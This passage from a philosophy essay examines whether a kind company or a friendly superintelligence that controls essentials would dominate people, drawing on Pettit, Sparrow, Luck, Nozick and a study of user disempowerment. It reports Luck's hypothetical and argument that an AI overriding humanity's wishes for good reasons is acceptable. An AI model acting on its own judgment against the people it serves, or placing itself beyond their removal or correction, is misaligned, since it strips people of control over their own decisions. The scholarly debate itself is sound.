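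Kramer's best example, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), is a gentle giant. The giant is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours easily, but he hates the idea and goes off to live alone in a cave. Kramer finds it hard to believe that the neighbours are much less free because of him.

The two accounts can rank the same towns differently. Suppose each resident of one town has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the company will cut off her water. In the next town, the residents control their own waterworks, but each has a 1 in 100 chance each year that a gang will seize the equipment and cut her off. If nothing else differs, Carter and Kramer should consider the people in the first town freer. Pettit would disagree, because the company already has power over them, while people in the second town only risk coming under a gang's power.

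Pettit distinguishes the power of an existing agent to interfere from the possibility that an agent with such power will appear. Both give people reason to worry in proportion to the risk. But he thinks living under someone's power is a separate ground for complaint, however small the risk becomes.

In practice the two sides may rarely disagree. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers whether they judge cases alike because power and likely interference usually go together. That is plausible for husbands and employers with legal power over others. The kind company is unusual because it has enormous power but the risk that it will interfere is close to zero.

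In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit argues that the probability view makes it too easy to become free. If a slave flatters his master and the master becomes less likely to interfere, the slave has apparently gained freedom by grovelling. Carter and Kramer can answer that he has also lost some, because he can no longer both speak his mind and be left alone. This is a good answer when people have to flatter, but the residents of the town don't have to, because the company would treat them well whatever they said.

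The town is also a hard case for Pettit. If everyone knew for certain that the company would stay kind, they might have no good reason to fear it, and so might pass his eyeball test while still living under its power. He could reply that they have reason to defer to anyone whose permission they depend on. But if nobody ever defers, and nobody would suffer for not deferring, the remaining complaint seems fairly small.

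Real people never have that certainty, because managers retire and owners sell, as Cursor's customers found out. The company's power is therefore worrying largely because its intentions might change, and Carter and Kramer can count that risk too.

### Whether a machine can dominate

The controller might be a machine instead of a company. Domination requires an agent, and Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. He has people and groups in mind, but software that reads sensors and keeps the water pressure steady arguably qualifies. It still wouldn't dominate anyone, because a dominator must be able to interfere at will and know that it can, and software of this kind cannot decide to punish a critic.

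Pettit holds that impersonal things such as poverty or sexist norms dominate people only by making it easier for others to dominate them. By the same reasoning, simple pump software could put residents under the power of whoever writes its updates.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. He argues that it would still dominate them, because it could choose to harm them and they could not stop it. Listening to their wishes would not be enough, he argues, because citizens can remove a government that fails to convince them, and he doubts that anyone could remove a superintelligence. He compares people under such an AI to the pets of kind owners.

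Sparrow considers a machine designed so that it could never want to harm people. Such a machine might preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. The second doubt is weak because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A fixed design would also prevent anyone from correcting the machine if its idea of people's interests were slightly wrong, but engineers who could correct it would themselves have power over everyone.

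Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks people object mainly to ranking below other people, which he calls subordination. In his theory, only individual human beings can subordinate someone, so neither a company nor a machine could subordinate the residents, although the owners might. On Pettit's reading of the theory, even a powerful person could end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power. People who would mind a rich family controlling their water, but wouldn't mind a machine controlling it, may share Kolodny's concern more than Pettit's.

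### Domination for good reasons

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. He first compares the superintelligence to God, who could also interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that even a perfectly good God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to reject that conclusion and therefore doubt Sparrow's reasoning.

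He then imagines two futures in which a friendly AI makes humanity rich, and people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one, the AI cannot act against human wishes and the attacks go ahead, while in the other it prevents them. Luck thinks the second is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. Parents also have power over their children that the children cannot check, and removing it entirely would make it hard to care for them. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

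The example shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth a loss of freedom, which most republicans would probably grant. It gives less support to the company, because supplying water does not require the power to overrule the whole town. The residents would be giving up control for little in return. Children grow up, and Luck does not claim that adults need the same care. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

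### Choosing a future together

Some decisions shape everybody's life, but no one can make them alone. A resident can decide how long to shower, but not whether the town should flood a valley for a new reservoir. Defenders of self-government think that making such choices together, as equals, is valuable whatever the result. If they are right, people who live under even the best controller lack something valuable, because they don't make these choices together.

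Suppose a company can predict exactly how a town's residents would vote, and builds a reservoir because 60% would have wanted it. The next town holds a vote and gets the same reservoir by the same margin. Its residents have argued with each other, made the decision and can regard it as theirs. Pettit's "tough-luck test" suggests that people who share control equally can put a defeat down to bad luck instead of someone's hostility or indifference. The 40% in the company's town have to trust that the company's decision was fair.

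Welfarists disagree. They hold that what matters is only how well people's lives go, so if lives in the two towns go equally well, neither arrangement is better. Richard Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) similarly argues that voting should be judged by its results. Welfarists can add that each voter has very little control to lose. If 20,000 people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 180. If each has a 51% chance of voting yes, it falls to about 1 in 10,000.

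That arithmetic doesn't refute the defenders of self-government, because people can take part in something without much changing the result, as one singer does in a choir of 200. A better challenge is to ask what they would give up for self-government. Suppose two more people died each year if the town ran its own water, because voters and councillors make worse decisions than the company. Anyone who thinks self-government has separate worth must say whether it is worth those two lives, and many people would say no. But many would also refuse to give up their vote for a 1% cut in their water bill. These answers suggest that people give self-government some weight, but less than survival.

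John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) contains an argument that even a welfarist can accept. Mill expected people to become passive in mind and character if a good despot managed all their affairs. If so, their lives would go worse in the end, however good the despot's decisions were. But this is a prediction about people, and evidence could show that it is wrong.

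### What the experience machine can show

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the usual argument that good experiences are not enough. The machine can give a person floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

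A machine-run economy is not an experience machine. The company's water is wet, and the residents' children and friendships are real. The example therefore counts against people who think that only experiences matter, but not against welfarists who count real friendship or real achievement as part of a good life. (Whether people can find enough to achieve without jobs is the question that Danaher and Bostrom discuss.)

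The example applies more closely if the residents falsely believe they are in charge, for instance because the company holds elections but throws away the ballots and does what it thinks best. The residents are still well supplied, but they only appear to govern themselves. Someone who objects to this even if no resident ever finds out must value governing more than the feeling of governing. Someone who objects only to the lie, though, might accept the same company if it dropped the elections and openly made all the decisions.

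Reactions to such examples are unreliable evidence. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave for their real lives. Roughly half preferred to stay, and most did if their real life was in a prison cell. People may refuse Nozick's machine partly because they prefer what they are used to, and people who had grown up with the company might defend it for the same reason.

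### Deferring to a system without losing autonomy

The residents might say that they handed these decisions over willingly, and people often defer to doctors and pilots without losing control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, counts a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Under this definition, following advice is not disempowering by itself.

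They used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, summarises the rates of severe risk:

| What the conversation risked | How often the risk was severe |
|---|---|
| Distorting the user's beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Replacing the user's value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Leading the user to act against their values | About 1 in 6,000 |

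These rates measure risk rather than confirmed harm, since the researchers could not see what users valued. Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to say they regret something.

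Disempowerment, as the study measures it, is different from domination. A user whom Claude badly misleads may still be under nobody's power, because they can close it and ask a friend instead. The company's residents could have accurate beliefs and their own values but no way to leave. Low rates of disempowerment in conversations are therefore no evidence that people would be free in a machine-run economy. The distinction does support part of what the residents might say, because they could defer willingly without losing their judgement. Pettit would still ask whether they could take the decisions back.

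### Depending on many people, or on one company

People already live on a system that nobody controls. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) traces a pencil's wood to the American west coast and its graphite to Ceylon. Millions of people, including loggers, miners and sailors, help to make the pencil, but nobody directs them all, and no single person knows how to make one from scratch. If people can live well on supply chains that nobody controls, it seems odd to object to a company that supplies them better. Asimov's Susan Calvin makes a similar argument when she claims that humanity never had a say in its future.

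Pettit thinks the important difference is that no one directs such an economy. He rejects the view that people are unfree whenever they live with forces they don't control, since they would then have to control every change in their language to be free. Impersonal forces can leave people poor or ill, and so unable to make some choices, but they have no will that people must please. If a single company replaced the undirected economy that makes pencils, people would depend on someone who could shut them out, which they had not done before.

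This answer does not help defenders of self-government, because nobody chose the pencil economy as a whole. They can reply that Read and Calvin exaggerate. Governments have banned child labour and taken lead out of petrol, so people have steered parts of the economy even though no one directs all of it. A welfarist would again judge by results, and prefer a kind company to a famine that nobody intends.

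Read's millions of workers also need each other. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a tradesman serves hundreds of customers and is a little obliged to them all, but not absolutely dependent on any one. A baker who refuses to serve a customer loses a sale, and the customer walks to the next shop. A company that refuses a resident loses almost nothing, while she loses everything it supplies. Pettit's definition reflects this difference by making domination depend on whether someone can interfere with "little or no difficulty or danger".

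The table sorts supply systems by the number of suppliers and by whether those suppliers need people.

| | Suppliers need people's work or custom | Suppliers do not need them |
|---|---|---|
| **Many suppliers** | The pencil economy: refusing someone costs a sale, and the person can go elsewhere | A hundred automated bakeries that give bread away: no single one can make anyone go hungry |
| **One supplier** | A mine that is a town's only employer: it can ruin any one worker, but not do without them all | The kind company: it can refuse anyone at almost no cost |

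The automated bakeries are the most interesting case for a machine-run economy. None of them has power over the residents, but the residents would still have to hope that the bakeries kept supplying bread. The favourable case assumes that they would.

The bakeries might combine against someone. Thomas Simpson raises a similar possibility against Pettit's whole theory, arguing that if the people can control the state, as Pettit requires, they can also dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit defend the theory in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit answers that people who could combine are not yet an agent with power over anyone. They become one only when each knows the others would back them. His example is a café full of hostile racists, where every customer knows the rest would join in if he told a newcomer to get out.

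By that test, a hundred bakeries with separate owners and software would probably not dominate anyone. But if one developer could switch off the software in all of them, that developer would have the same power over residents as a single supplier.

The market economy that produces pencils also gives many people power over what others need. A graphite miner in Ceylon may have had only one employer within reach, and Pettit regards an employer who can fire staff at will as a modern version of the kindly master. If such a worker received food and water whether or not the employer was pleased, the employer would lose the power that weighs most on the worker's daily life. Pettit has defended a basic income partly for this reason. But the worker would then depend on the new supplier, and would be freer only if people had more control over that supplier than the miner had over the mine.
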